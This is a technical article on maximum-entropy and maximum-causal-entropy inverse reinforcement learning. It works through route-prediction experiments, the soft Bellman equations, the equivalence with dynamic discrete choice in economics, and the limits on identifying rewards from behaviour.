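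The earlier model gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q*), where Q* is the reward of taking the action and then following the best path. The best paths from both roads out of A are equally good, so each road has a probability of 50%. Route 3 uses one road and has a probability of 50%, while routes 1 and 2 share the other and have 25% each. On the way back, the choice at B is among three separate roads, so the model gives each route a probability of 1/3.

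Ziebart and colleagues objected that in such a model the best path may not be the most probable. If route 3 is slightly worse than the others, with a reward of −0.2, the action-based model gives it a probability of 45% and each of the better routes 27.5%. The path model gives route 3 a probability of 29% and each of the others 35.5%.

The original algorithm cuts paths off at a fixed length. Snoswell and colleagues found that the existing implementations they reviewed only approximate the expected totals. Their exact algorithm learned better rewards in their experiments.

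### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 25 taxi drivers. Over 12 weeks, GPS loggers recorded more than 100,000 miles of driving, which they divided into about 13,000 trips. They discarded the roughly 30% that were too short, too circular or too noisy, trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the other 7,403 trips. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described each route by its miles of each type of road and its number of each type of turn. Given the start and end of a trip, each method had to predict the route:

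| Method | Route distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum Margin Planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Action-based model | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Best route under the action-based model's weights | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

The differences are statistically significant but modest. Ziebart and colleagues compared each trip with a fixed class of reasonably good routes, rather than all possible routes, to save time and limit loops. They therefore tested the principle on an easier problem than the one the theory describes.

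The test measured how well the learned reward predicted drivers' routes. The learned weights implied, for example, a penalty of 1.4 seconds for each road segment on top of its other features, but nobody knew the drivers' true penalties. Two rewards that give every route the same probability would get the same score.

A learned reward still has advantages over a table of habits. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart and colleagues compared their model with Markov models, which predict the next turn from what drivers did before at the same junction. The best of these correctly predicted 86.2% of 55,725 turns. Making the destination more precise reduced their accuracy, because few past trips had gone from that junction to that exact place. The maximum-entropy model reached 91.0%, and 93.2% once it included the time of day, the day of the week and traffic reports. It assigns weights to features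 such as road type, so it also applies to destinations that no driver in the data had visited.

Both taxi papers fitted a single θ to all 25 drivers, but people differ in the routes they prefer. When Ziebart and colleagues asked 21 students to choose among seven routes for a familiar journey, no route got more than eight votes under any conditions. A single θ models such disagreement as one person's randomness. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) keeps the 2008 formula but fits separate weights to each group of demonstrators, using an algorithm that also infers who belongs to which group. The paper tests this on 20 unlabelled paths from two simulated types of walker, one that liked grass and one that liked rocks.

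Their method also infers which squares are forbidden. It correctly marked the water that both types avoided, but it also wrongly marked some ordinary squares because neither type had visited them. Forbidding an unvisited square removes paths from Z, which can only raise the probability of the paths that the demonstrators took.

### Routes in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2024) tested the same idea at a much larger scale, fitting 360 million parameters to Google Maps trips. It compared learned rewards with a baseline that chose routes by travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the whole route. The learned rewards raised accuracy by 15.9% for driving, from about 43% of trips to about 50%, and by 24.1% for mopeds and other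 two-wheelers.

Not all of this gain is due to maximum entropy. The winning method is a hybrid, which applies the maximum-entropy calculation to the next few steps and assumes the single best route after that. Barnes and colleagues also ran the separate methods on driving trips in nine urban areas, with these shares of exactly matched routes:

| Method | Linear reward | Neural network plus a weight for every road segment |
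|---|---|---|
| Maximum Margin Planning (LEARCH version) | 42.4% | 46.8% |
| Action-based model | 45.2% | 49.9% |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2% | 50.1% |
| Hybrid | 45.5% | 50.3% |

Maximum entropy again beats the margin method, but its lead over the action-based model has almost disappeared. With a linear reward, the action-based model is ahead by 0.03 percentage points, too little to matter in a test of 360,000 trips. Adding parameters to the reward helped every method more than switching between the three probabilistic methods did.

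The most accurate version of the hybrid looked ten steps ahead and trained 70% faster than plain maximum entropy. Barnes and colleagues suspect that drivers weigh all the nearby options and approximate the rest. If so, the hybrid would also be a better model of their behaviour, but the evidence for this is a small difference in accuracy.

Barnes and colleagues also ran into a problem that Ziebart and colleagues had noted in 2008, which is that Z can be infinite even when every road has a cost. Suppose that every junction offers three ways to keep driving, each with a cost of 1. Each extra road multiplies the number of routes by 3 but divides the weight of each by only about 2.7, so the total weight grows without limit as routes get longer. Barnes and colleagues proved exactly when this happens and avoided it by choosing their starting weights and learning rates carefully. The action-based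 model and Maximum Margin Planning do not have this problem, because they use only best paths.

One of their examples shows why accurate prediction is weak evidence that a reward is true. The map data wrongly marked a road in Nottingham as private because it had a gate, although the gate is never closed. The model compensated with a large positive reward on the gated segment. This improved its routes, but someone who read the reward as a list of preferences would wrongly conclude that drivers enjoy passing the gate.

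### When similar paths count separately

The path model's treatment of the three routes seems less appealing if routes 1 and 2 are nearly the same. Suppose they differ only in which side of a small park they pass. A driver with no preference might well see two options, the direct road and the road by the park, and choose each half the time. The path model treats the routes as three separate options, so it gives the road by the park a probability of 2/3. The action-based model gives 50% to the direct road and 25% to each route past the park, which seems more sensible here, but only because the fork happens to come after the first choice.

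Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) argue in *LESS is More* that this is a general flaw. If one path goes left around an obstacle and an equally good one goes right, the Boltzmann model gives each a probability of 0.5. Adding two near-copies of the right-hand path lowers the probability of going left to 0.25. The model's choice rule comes from mathematical psychology, and its critics had already raised the same objection about duplicate options. The problem is worse for robot movements, because any movement has a continuum of near-copies, and some movements have more room for them than others.

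The problem distorts the inferred reward as well as the predictions. Suppose one path goes left, three near-identical paths go right, and a demonstrator with no preference goes left half the time. With one feature for going left, matching that frequency requires e^θ/(e^θ + 3) = 0.5, so θ = log 3, or about 1.1. This positive weight wrongly indicates a clear preference for the left.

Bobu and colleagues tested the objection on people recruited online. A control group saw one good path on each side of an obstacle, and 47.5% chose the left one. Another group saw the same left path and three similar ones on the right. The Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of this group would go left, while their own model, LESS, predicted 47.5%. In fact 41% did, which differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS one. With only 37 people in the second group, though, the data are also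 compatible with a moderate effect of the extra paths.

LESS divides the weight of each path by the number of paths like it:

p(ζ) ∝ exp(R(ζ)) / (total similarity of ζ to all paths).

The designer must choose which features make two paths similar and how quickly similarity falls with distance. Nearly identical paths then share their probability instead of each adding more.

The evidence that LESS infers better rewards is mixed. In simulations, each model recovered rewards more accurately when the simulated demonstrator followed that model, so the benefit of LESS depends on which model describes people better. Bobu and colleagues also had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. A computer can't sum over every possible arm movement, so the learner compares each demonstration with a random sample of movements. Nobody knew the true rewards in these tasks, so the only available measure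 was how consistent the learner's answers were across samples. In two of the three tasks, LESS was more consistent when it learned from a single demonstration, but the Boltzmann model was more consistent when it learned from all 12 people at once.

There is also a reply that stays within the maximum-entropy framework. Entropy treats all paths alike before the constraints come in, and the designer can replace that uniform starting point with a reference distribution q. Snoswell and colleagues reformulate the method in this way. Instead of maximising entropy, the learner minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q, Σ P(ζ) log(P(ζ)/q(ζ)), under the same constraints. The solution is

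P(ζ) ∝ q(ζ) exp(θ·f_ζ).

With a uniform q, this reduces to the original method. If q gives 1/2 to the left path and 1/6 to each of the three on the right, the method correctly infers θ = 0 for the demonstrator who goes left half the time. LESS has the same form, with q(ζ) inversely proportional to the density of trajectories around ζ.

The behaviour with the highest entropy is the least committed only relative to a way of counting options. Jaynes met this difficulty with continuous quantities, where the answer changes with the choice of parameters, and concluded that maximum entropy needed a further principle there. In inverse reinforcement learning, the designer has to supply the reference distribution q, and a bad choice can hide the preferences the learner is looking for. If q is the demonstrator's own observed distribution of paths, it already matches every feature, so the method returns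 reward weights of θ = 0 whatever the demonstrator wants.

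## Maximum causal entropy for random outcomes

The 2008 formula gives each path a probability proportional to exp(reward), which treats the whole path as the demonstrator's choice. When outcomes are random, the demonstrator chooses only part of the path, just as a lottery player picks the ticket but not the winning number. To cover such cases, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied each path's weight by the probability of the chance events along it. The resulting model treats those events as if the demonstrator could partly choose them.

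### A gamble and a sure reward

Suppose a demonstrator can take a sure reward of 1 or a gamble that pays 2 or 0 with equal chance. Both options are worth 1 on average. The formula gives these probabilities:

| Path | Chance | exp(reward) | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure reward | 1 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 0.393 |
| Gamble and win | 0.5 | 7.39 | 3.69 | 0.534 |
| Gamble and lose | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.072 |

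The gamble has a total probability of about 0.61, although it is no better than the sure reward. The table also implies that gamblers win 88% of the time, which nobody can do with a fair coin.

The weight of winning, ½ × exp(2), equals exp(2 − 0.69), because log ½ is about −0.69. In effect, the demonstrator can choose a certain win with its reward reduced by 0.69 to 1.31, which is still more than the sure reward. In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) objected that the earlier approach makes unrealistic predictions because the agent seems to accept a penalty in order to ignore the real randomness.

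Large losses barely affect the probability that the formula gives a gamble. If losing this gamble gave a reward of −100, its average payoff would be −49, but the formula would still give it a probability of 0.58. The losing path would have a weight of almost zero, which would not reduce the weight of the winning path. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* has a similar example, in which a shortcut leads to the goal half the time and to a reward of −100 otherwise.

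The error also distorts inferred rewards. Suppose the reward is θ times the money received. For the gamble with the loss of 100, no θ brings the probability of gambling below about 35%, so the formula cannot fit a sensible demonstrator who always refuses. In the original gamble, someone who cares only about the average payoff has no reason to prefer either option, however much they like money. But if they gamble half the time, the only θ that fits is zero, which would mean that they don't care about money.

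*Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2009) described the group's first treatment of random outcomes as approximate. It proposed measuring the entropy of paths relative to a reference distribution built from the transition probabilities. A reference distribution alone would give the same formula as before, because it only multiplies each path's weight by the probability of its chance events. The model must also keep the real transition probabilities, so that a fair coin still has a one-half chance of landing heads.

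### The entropy of the choices alone

The 2010 paper makes this an explicit condition and changes what the learner maximises. Causal entropy is the summed uncertainty of each action given only what the demonstrator knew when choosing it:

H(A‖S) = Σ_t H(A_t | S_1, …, S_t, A_1, …, A_(t−1)),

where S_t and A_t are the state and action at step t. Ordinary conditional entropy, H(A|S), instead conditions each action on the whole sequence of states, including those still to come. The distinction comes from the theory of directed information, which engineers use to analyse communication channels with feedback.

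For a demonstrator who takes the gamble half the time, the causal entropy is log 2, or 0.69. The conditional entropy is zero, because the payoff reveals which option they took. The entropy of the whole path is 1.04, because it includes the coin's uncertainty whenever they gamble. Maximising path entropy therefore favours actions with uncertain outcomes, even if the coin stays fair. Here it would give a 2/3 probability of gambling.

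The learner's problem is to

maximise H(A‖S)

subject to E[Σ_t f(S_t, A_t)] = f̃ and Σ_a π(a|s) = 1 in every state,

with the transition probabilities held at their real values. As before, f̃ is the demonstrator's average feature totals. In a Markov decision process with features that add up over the steps, the solution depends only on the current state and, if the horizon is finite, the time left.

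### The soft Bellman equations

The Lagrange multipliers θ again become reward weights, with r(s, a) = θ·f(s, a). For any given θ, the remaining task is to find the policy that maximises

E[Σ_t γ^t (r(s_t, a_t) − log π(a_t|s_t))].

This is the expected reward plus the causal entropy, both discounted by γ. (The 2010 paper has no discounting, so γ = 1 there.) A policy is soft-optimal if it maximises expected reward plus λ times the entropy of its action choices, and here λ = 1.

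The learner can solve this one state at a time, working back from the last step. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting soft-optimally afterwards. The best action probabilities in state s maximise

Σ_a π(a|s) (Q(s, a) − log π(a|s)).

With a multiplier η to keep the sum of the probabilities at 1, setting the derivative to zero gives Q(s, a) − log π(a|s) − 1 − η = 0. Each probability is therefore proportional to exp Q(s, a). Substituting these probabilities back in gives the value of the state, log Σ_a exp Q(s, a). The full solution is

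Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s')],

V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a),

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

These are the soft Bellman equations. They replace the maximum of Q(s, a) over actions in the ordinary Bellman equations with a smooth version, log Σ_a exp Q(s, a), which exceeds the maximum by at most log n when there are n actions.

The soft Bellman equations take a smooth maximum over the demonstrator's options and a plain average over random outcomes. In the gamble example, the sure reward has Q = 1, and the gamble has Q = ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1. V is log(2e), or 1.69, so each option has a probability of exp(1 − 1.69) = 0.5. If losing gives a reward of −100 instead of 0, the gamble's Q falls to −49 and the probability of gambling is practically zero. The 2008 formula goes wrong because it applies the smooth maximum to the coin as well, which gives the original gamble a Q of log(½e² + ½), or 1.43.

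When outcomes are certain and there is no discounting, V(s) equals log Z(s) from the backward pass, and the model gives the same path probabilities as the 2008 model. The criticism therefore doesn't affect the taxi results, because Ziebart and colleagues had modelled the roads as deterministic.

The equations can also explain the demonstrator in the two rooms who heads for B 80% of the time. Exact optimality could explain this behaviour only as indifference. From either room, the two buttons differ in value by γ(V(B) − V(A)), which must equal log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. Both rooms offer the same two destinations, so V(B) − V(A) equals R(B) − R(A). With γ = 0.5, the reward in B must exceed the reward in A by 2.77. With γ = 0.9, the difference would be 1.54, so the answer depends on the discount factor, unlike the condition for exact optimality.

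### Fitting the weights

Training repeats a backward pass, a forward pass and a gradient step, as in the 2008 method. But the backward pass now solves the soft Bellman equations for the current θ, and the forward pass uses the transition probabilities as well as the policy.

The data may contain luck that no policy can match in expectation. Suppose the demonstrator gambles in 10 of 20 rounds and wins 7 times, so that their average payoff is 1.2. Every policy has an expected payoff of 1, so trying to match 1.2 would make θ grow without limit. Ziebart and colleagues avoid this by calculating f̃ from the demonstrator's action probabilities and the known transition probabilities, which gives 1. Their solution also requires every action to have a positive probability. A demonstrator who always does the same thing violates this requirement, but letting the features match within a small tolerance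 solves the problem.

Maximum likelihood again gives the same gradient, but *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that this now requires the frequencies of outcomes in the data to match the transition probabilities, as they nearly do in a large dataset. The likelihood version also works with rewards not linear in θ, such as neural networks. Feature matching no longer justifies these rewards, though the *Primer* notes that they seem to work well in practice.

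### What the prediction guarantee covers

Ziebart and colleagues extended the forecasting game behind Jaynes's principle to sequential choices. The forecaster assigns probabilities to each action using only what has already happened, and the adversary can pick any policy with the given feature expectations. Forecasting with the maximum-causal-entropy policy gives the lowest worst-case log loss.

If money is the only feature in the gamble, every policy has the same feature expectations, so the adversary can pick any policy. A forecaster who gives the gamble a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 whatever the demonstrator does. A forecaster who follows the 2008 formula gives it 61%, and has a loss of 0.93 if the demonstrator always takes the sure reward.

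The guarantee requires known transition probabilities and correct feature expectations. It doesn't require the demonstrator to be soft-optimal, or even to have a reward.

Ziebart and colleagues compared the two models in a simulated pursuit game. Three agents moved on a 4 × 4 grid where each move could fail, and each agent liked or disliked sharing a square with each of the others. After training on five runs of 40 steps, the causal model consistently predicted the agents' actions in a further run better than the 2008 approach. The agents followed optimal policies for randomly drawn planning horizons, not soft-optimal policies, so the causal model did better even though its account of their randomness was wrong.

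In another simulation, Ziebart and colleagues recorded five imperfect attempts to hover a helicopter. They learned one cost function from these attempts with Maximum Margin Planning and another with maximum causal entropy, then computed the best controller for each. Maximum Margin Planning did badly because no cost function made the imperfect flights optimal. The controller from maximum causal entropy did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true costs, which the theory guarantees when costs are quadratic, as they were here.

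### Finite and infinite horizons

With a finite horizon, the policy depends on how many steps remain. In the two-room example, the demonstrator collects the current room's reward whichever button they press, so the last press doesn't affect the total reward. With a reward difference of 2.77, a soft-optimal demonstrator heads for B 80% of the time at every step before the last, then presses each button half the time at the last step.

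With an infinite horizon, there is no last step to start from, and the policy is the same at all times. Bloem and Bambos (2014), in *Infinite time horizon maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, extended the method to this case by discounting both the entropy and the features. Zhou, Bloem and Bambos (2018), in *Infinite Time Horizon Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, added a version that maximises average entropy per step and showed that both versions can be rewritten as convex problems.

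The learner starts with any guess at Q and applies the soft Bellman equations repeatedly. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the process converges to a single solution whenever γ is below 1. Ten rounds cut the error to at most a thousandth of its starting size when γ = 0.5, but may remove only about a tenth of it when γ = 0.99.

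Tasks that end early fit this framework if we treat the demonstrator as staying forever in a final state with its own reward. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* warns that software often sets that reward to zero without the user noticing. When the final reward is zero and the learned reward can only be positive before the end, the learner will try to prolong the episode whatever the demonstrations show. In a simulated hopping task where falling ends the episode, this incentive alone can produce behaviour that looks competent.

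### The same equations in economics

Economists had already derived the same policy from different assumptions. In 1987, John Rust extended an economic theory of one-off choices to sequences of choices, an approach called dynamic discrete choice. In his model, people always choose the best option, but their choices look random to an observer who cannot see all their reasons. For example, a demonstrator who usually goes to room B might go to A on days when a friend is there.

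The model adds a private shock ε(a) to the reward of each action, and the demonstrator chooses the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a). The demonstrator sees the shocks before choosing, but the observer never does. Rawat and Rust set out the model's assumptions about the shocks: they add to the observed reward, are independent across actions and over time given the state, and do not affect which state comes next. They also follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right.

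The Gumbel distribution makes the calculation easy. Leaving aside a constant that sets the average shock to zero, the probability that Q(s, a) + ε(a) is at most x is exp(−e^(Q(s,a) − x)). The probability that all the options are at most x is the product of these terms,

exp(−e^(−x) Σ_a e^(Q(s,a))).

This is another Gumbel distribution. Its mean, the expected value of the best option, is log Σ_a exp Q(s, a), which equals V(s) in the soft Bellman equations. The probability that action a is best is exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), which is the soft-optimal policy.

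Kang proves that the two models are fully equivalent. With the same reward, discount factor and transition probabilities, they give every sequence of states and actions the same probability, so no amount of such data can distinguish them. This holds when the scale of the shocks and the entropy bonus's λ are both 1, and a different scale corresponds to a different λ. If the shocks have a nonzero mean, all values shift by a constant and the policy stays the same.

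In the economic model, the entropy bonus is the average shock that people gain by choosing well. When someone chooses an action that has probability π(a|s), its shock averages −log π(a|s). For the demonstrator who chooses B 80% of the time, the shock averages 0.22 when they choose B and 1.61 when they choose A, since choosing A takes an unusually large shock. The overall average is 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 0.50, which is the entropy of the choice.

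The action-based model from the taxi test has no such equivalence. It adds randomness to the current choice, but it computes Q values as if every later choice will be exactly optimal for the observed rewards. Rust's demonstrator expects new shocks and plans to take advantage of them.

The two fields also arrived at similar algorithms. Rust's nested fixed-point algorithm adjusts the reward in an outer loop and solves the soft Bellman equations in an inner one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* shows that this algorithm, maximum causal entropy and two faster methods from economics all belong to one class of optimisation problems. Rawat and Rust describe one of the faster methods, which first estimates the policy directly from the recorded choices. For a linear reward with K features, it then solves K + 1 systems of linear equations once, instead of solving the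 soft Bellman equations again for every θ. However, errors in the estimated policy make the reward estimate less precise.

### A rule for forecasting or a theory of the demonstrator

Maximum causal entropy, used as a principle of inference, does not require a theory of why the demonstrator's behaviour varies. In 2009, Ziebart and colleagues listed information hidden from the observer and intrinsically random choice as possible sources of the variation, but left the question open. The prediction guarantee holds in either case. However, calling θ the demonstrator's reward requires a claim about how the demonstrator chooses, as it does with the 2008 method.

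One such claim is that demonstrators value randomness for its own sake. Rawat and Rust doubt this, since it is unclear why people would care about the entropy of their own policy. They mention another interpretation, in which entropy measures the effort of gathering information about the options, but the result they cite covers only a single choice. In *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Pitombeira-Neto, Santos and colleagues (2021) argue instead that drivers don't choose their routes by chance, and that their choices look random because the observer has missed some of the features that influence them.

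Hidden reasons are more plausible than a taste for randomness, but the exact equivalence also depends on the other assumptions about the shocks. Rawat and Rust call the Gumbel distribution and independence over time restrictive, and say economists adopted them largely to keep the calculations manageable. Roadworks that last a month, for example, give a driver the same hidden reason every day, which violates independence. The violation can show up in data as choices that are more alike from day to day than the model predicts. The entropy account makes the same predictions, so it fails the same test.

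The reason for the randomness matters to anyone who wants to help the demonstrator. Suppose that B is worth log 4, or 1.39, more than A in a single choice, and that the demonstrator chooses B 80% of the time. An assistant offers to take them to B every time. Counting A as worth zero, the average value to the demonstrator is:

| Why they sometimes choose A | Free choice | Always B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden reasons | 1.61 | 1.39 |
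| A taste for randomness | 1.61 | 1.39 |
| Mistakes | 1.11 | 1.39 |

The offer helps a demonstrator who makes mistakes and harms one who has hidden reasons, although both choose B equally often and the learner infers the same θ for both.

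## What maximum entropy settles and what it leaves open

Under maximum entropy, the soft Bellman equations determine exactly one policy for each reward. But many rewards can lead to the same policy, so maximum entropy generally does not identify a single reward.

Under maximum entropy, the zero reward again fits only behaviour that is as random as possible. The same is true of any other trivial reward, including the shaped table for the two rooms in which the penalties and bonuses cancelled out. If a demonstrator heads for B 80% of the time, none of these rewards fits.

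### One free number per state

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards remain. Suppose a learner knows the demonstrator's policy, the transition probabilities, γ and λ, and the policy gives every action a positive probability. Choose any number v(s) for each state. Then the reward

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')]

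makes π the soft-optimal policy and v(s) the value of each state. Every reward that fits the policy has this form for some v.

The proof is short. With a general λ, the soft-optimal policy is π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ). Taking logarithms and writing out Q gives

λ log π(a|s) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s')] − V(s),

which rearranges to the formula with v = V. Every reward that fits therefore has the stated form. For the converse, pick any v and define r by the formula. If v gives the values of the states, then Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[v(s')] = λ log π(a|s) + v(s), and

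λ log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/λ) = v(s) + λ log Σ_a π(a|s) = v(s),

because the probabilities add up to 1. So v solves the soft Bellman equations, which have only one solution when γ is below 1. The soft-optimal policy is exp((Q(s, a) − v(s))/λ), which equals π(a|s).

Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n free numbers, one per state. The terms in v are potential shaping, so shaping is the only freedom left under soft optimality when rewards depend on the state and action. Kang traces this result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it for dynamic discrete choice in 2002.

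### The same record, opposite predictions

In the two rooms there are four rewards and two free numbers. One of the two only adds a constant to every reward, so the difference v(B) − v(A) is the one that matters. Take γ = 0.5 and λ = 1 again, with the demonstrator who heads for B 80% of the time. Setting v = 0 gives the log-policy reward, r(s, a) = log π(a|s). Setting v(B) − v(A) = 2 log 4, or about 2.773, gives a reward that depends only on the room:

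| Room | Button | Log-policy reward | Room reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | −1.61 | 0 |
| A | move | −0.22 | 0 |
| B | stay | −0.22 | 2.77 |
| B | move | −1.61 | 2.77 |

Under the log-policy reward, a person likes pressing certain buttons and doesn't care which room they end up in, while under the room reward they want to be in B. Both rewards produce the 80% policy exactly, so we can't distinguish them using records of behaviour in this building, however long.

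Now suppose the buttons swap effects, so that "move" keeps the occupant in the same room and "stay" takes them to the other one. Someone with the log-policy reward still presses "move" in A 80% of the time, and now spends most of their time in A. Someone with the room reward presses "move" in A only 20% of the time, because "stay" now leads to B.

Other predictions are also possible. If d stands for v(B) − v(A), the probability of pressing "move" in A after the swap is 4/(4 + e^d). Every d fits the original record, so this probability could be anything between 0 and 1. Fixing v requires something beyond this record, such as a rule that the reward depends only on the room, or a second record made under different conditions.

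The model assumes very little when the reward is unrestricted, because any policy that gives every action a positive probability is soft-optimal when the reward is its own logarithm. A demonstrator who presses "move" in A because that button is bigger fits the model as well as one who wants to reach B, so no single such policy can refute it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that if the permitted rewards are the logarithms of some set of policies, fitting a reward by maximum causal entropy gives the same answer as fitting a policy from that set directly to the recorded actions.

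### What the behaviour does settle

The log-policy reward is still useful for comparing policies in the same environment. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) uses it for this purpose in place of the unknown reward. Shaping cancels in such comparisons, so the difference in value between two policies is the same for every reward in the family.

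For an agent that starts from A, for example, the log-policy reward makes always heading for B worth 2 × (−0.22), or about −0.45, and always staying in A worth 2 × (−1.61), or about −3.22. The difference is 2.77. Under the room reward, the two policies are worth 2.77 and 0, so the difference is the same.

The behaviour also determines what the demonstrator would do if some actions were removed, provided that the remaining ones lead where they did before, because shaping still cancels. In the building with three rooms, where the true rewards were 0.9 for A, 1 for B and −1 for C, a soft-optimal demonstrator with γ = 0.5 and λ = 1 goes to A 41% of the time, to B 43% and to C 16%. If someone removes the buttons for B, every reward that fits these frequencies correctly predicts that the demonstrator will choose A 72% of the time.

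### What linear features settle

A reward of the form θ·f(s, a) usually has far fewer free parameters than a table of rewards, and whether θ is unique depends on the features. If two weight vectors lead to the same policy, their rewards differ only by shaping. So θ is unique only if no weighted sum of the features, with weights not all zero, is pure shaping.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour express this through the curvature of the function the learner minimises, which is the highest achievable sum of reward and entropy, minus the demonstrator's reward. Moving θ along a flat direction does not change behaviour. They prove that in finite-horizon problems the flat directions are the same at every θ, so a learner can test for them at any θ before solving the problem.

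The reward weights θ are also hard to estimate in nearly flat directions, where changing them barely affects behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the squared error in θ, weighted by the curvature, shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded trajectories. Because the curvature is small in nearly flat directions, θ can be far off along them even when the weighted error is small.

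If the only feature in the two rooms is 1 in B and 0 in A, there are no flat directions, and the weight must be 2.77. Suppose the designer adds a second feature, which is 1 whenever the demonstrator presses the button that led to B in the original building. Being in B and choosing B sound like different things to care about. But each such press puts the demonstrator in B one step later, when rewards count half as much. For anyone who starts in A, the discounted time in B is therefore always half the discounted number of presses. Matching one total automatically matches the other, and every pair of weights with

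θ_room/2 + θ_button = log 4

fits the behaviour. The weights (2.77, 0) give the room reward, and (0, 1.39) give the log-policy reward plus a constant.

### What the fitting procedure chooses

Software still has to return something, so a detail of the fitting procedure often makes the choice. Many learners penalise large weights, as Ziebart and colleagues did in their taxi work. Even a penalty too light to disturb the fit determines which of the equally good answers comes out:

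| Light penalty on | θ_room | θ_button | Presses "move" in A after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared weights | 0.55 | 1.11 | 70% |
| Absolute weights | 0 | 1.39 | 80% |
| Absolute weights, with time in B in minutes | 0.92 | 0 | 20% |

In the last row, each step lasts three minutes and the designer has recorded time in B in minutes instead of steps. This makes the room feature three times as large, so a smaller weight on it has the same effect on the reward, and the penalty favours it. Changing the unit moves the prediction from 80% to 20%, although nothing about the demonstrator has changed.

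With a more flexible reward, the starting point of the search can determine which reward is recovered. Cao and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulated problem with 10 states and 5 actions, where even the exact policy leaves 10 degrees of freedom in the 50 unknown rewards. They gave the learner that policy and the exact transition probabilities, then ran a standard gradient method from six random starting points. The fit was almost perfect each time, and the policy errors they show are around one ten-thousandth, but the recovered rewards were wrong. More data could not have helped, because the learner already had the complete policy.

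The same ambiguity arises when the reward is a neural network that takes the state and action as inputs, and the network's architecture, its initial weights and the point at which training stops can all affect which reward is learned. It also arises in a road model with a separate weight for every segment, like the largest ones fitted to Google Maps trips. Adding 1 to the weight of every road into a junction and subtracting 1 from the weight of every road out of it would change a map of the learned weights, but not any driver's choice of route.

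### Scale, missing states and perfect consistency

Even if v were known, the behaviour would determine only the ratio of the reward to λ. Doubling r, v and λ together leaves the policy unchanged. In the two-room example, the difference in the room reward is 2.77 if λ is 1 and 5.55 if λ is 2. Van der Laan and colleagues follow the usual practice of setting λ to 1 and measuring rewards in the resulting units.

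A wrong λ multiplies the whole reward by a constant, so it does little harm if the reward is only used to rank policies. It matters when someone compares the strength of two people's preferences, because a person with mild preferences who chooses carefully can behave exactly like a person with strong preferences who chooses erratically. It also matters when a designer adds another term to the learned reward, such as a monetary cost.

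The theorem also requires the action probabilities in every state. Cao and colleagues point out that a soft-optimal demonstrator sometimes takes every action, so an unlimited record will cover all the states if each is reachable from every other. A real record is finite and may miss some states. In a state it misses, the learner knows neither v(s) nor the action probabilities, so all k rewards there are free instead of just one number.

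As with the 2008 method, no finite reward fits a demonstrator who always takes the same action in a given state, because the formula contains log π(a|s), which is minus infinity for actions never taken. In the two-room example, the room reward differs between the rooms by 2.77 if the demonstrator heads for B 80% of the time, by 9.2 at 99% and by 18.4 at 99.99%.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* suggests that most sensible algorithms would treat an action that never occurs as a rare one. This gives a finite answer, but its size then depends on the algorithm. If a learner adds one imaginary press of the wrong button to 1,000 recorded presses in each room, the difference is 13.8. With a million recorded presses in each room, it would be 27.6 for the same perfectly consistent person.

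Maximum entropy can rank the options a demonstrator usually rejects only because the demonstrator sometimes takes them, so the information about second choices also disappears as the demonstrator becomes more consistent. In the three rooms with λ = 0.01, the demonstrator still goes to A about 0.7% of the time and practically never to C, so a long record shows that A is better than C. With λ = 0.001, the demonstrator practically never goes to either, so the record no longer shows which is better.

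### Whether the 2008 model is short-sighted

Cao and colleagues remark that many methods built on the 2008 trajectory formula implicitly treat the demonstrator as myopic. In that formula, each action on a path contributes a factor of exp(r(s, a)) to the path's probability. When a demonstrator with policy π produces the path, each action contributes a factor of π(a|s) instead. Apart from a constant, the two factors match at every step if r(s, a) = log π(a|s). Under this log-policy reward, every state has the same value, so the demonstrator gains nothing by looking ahead.

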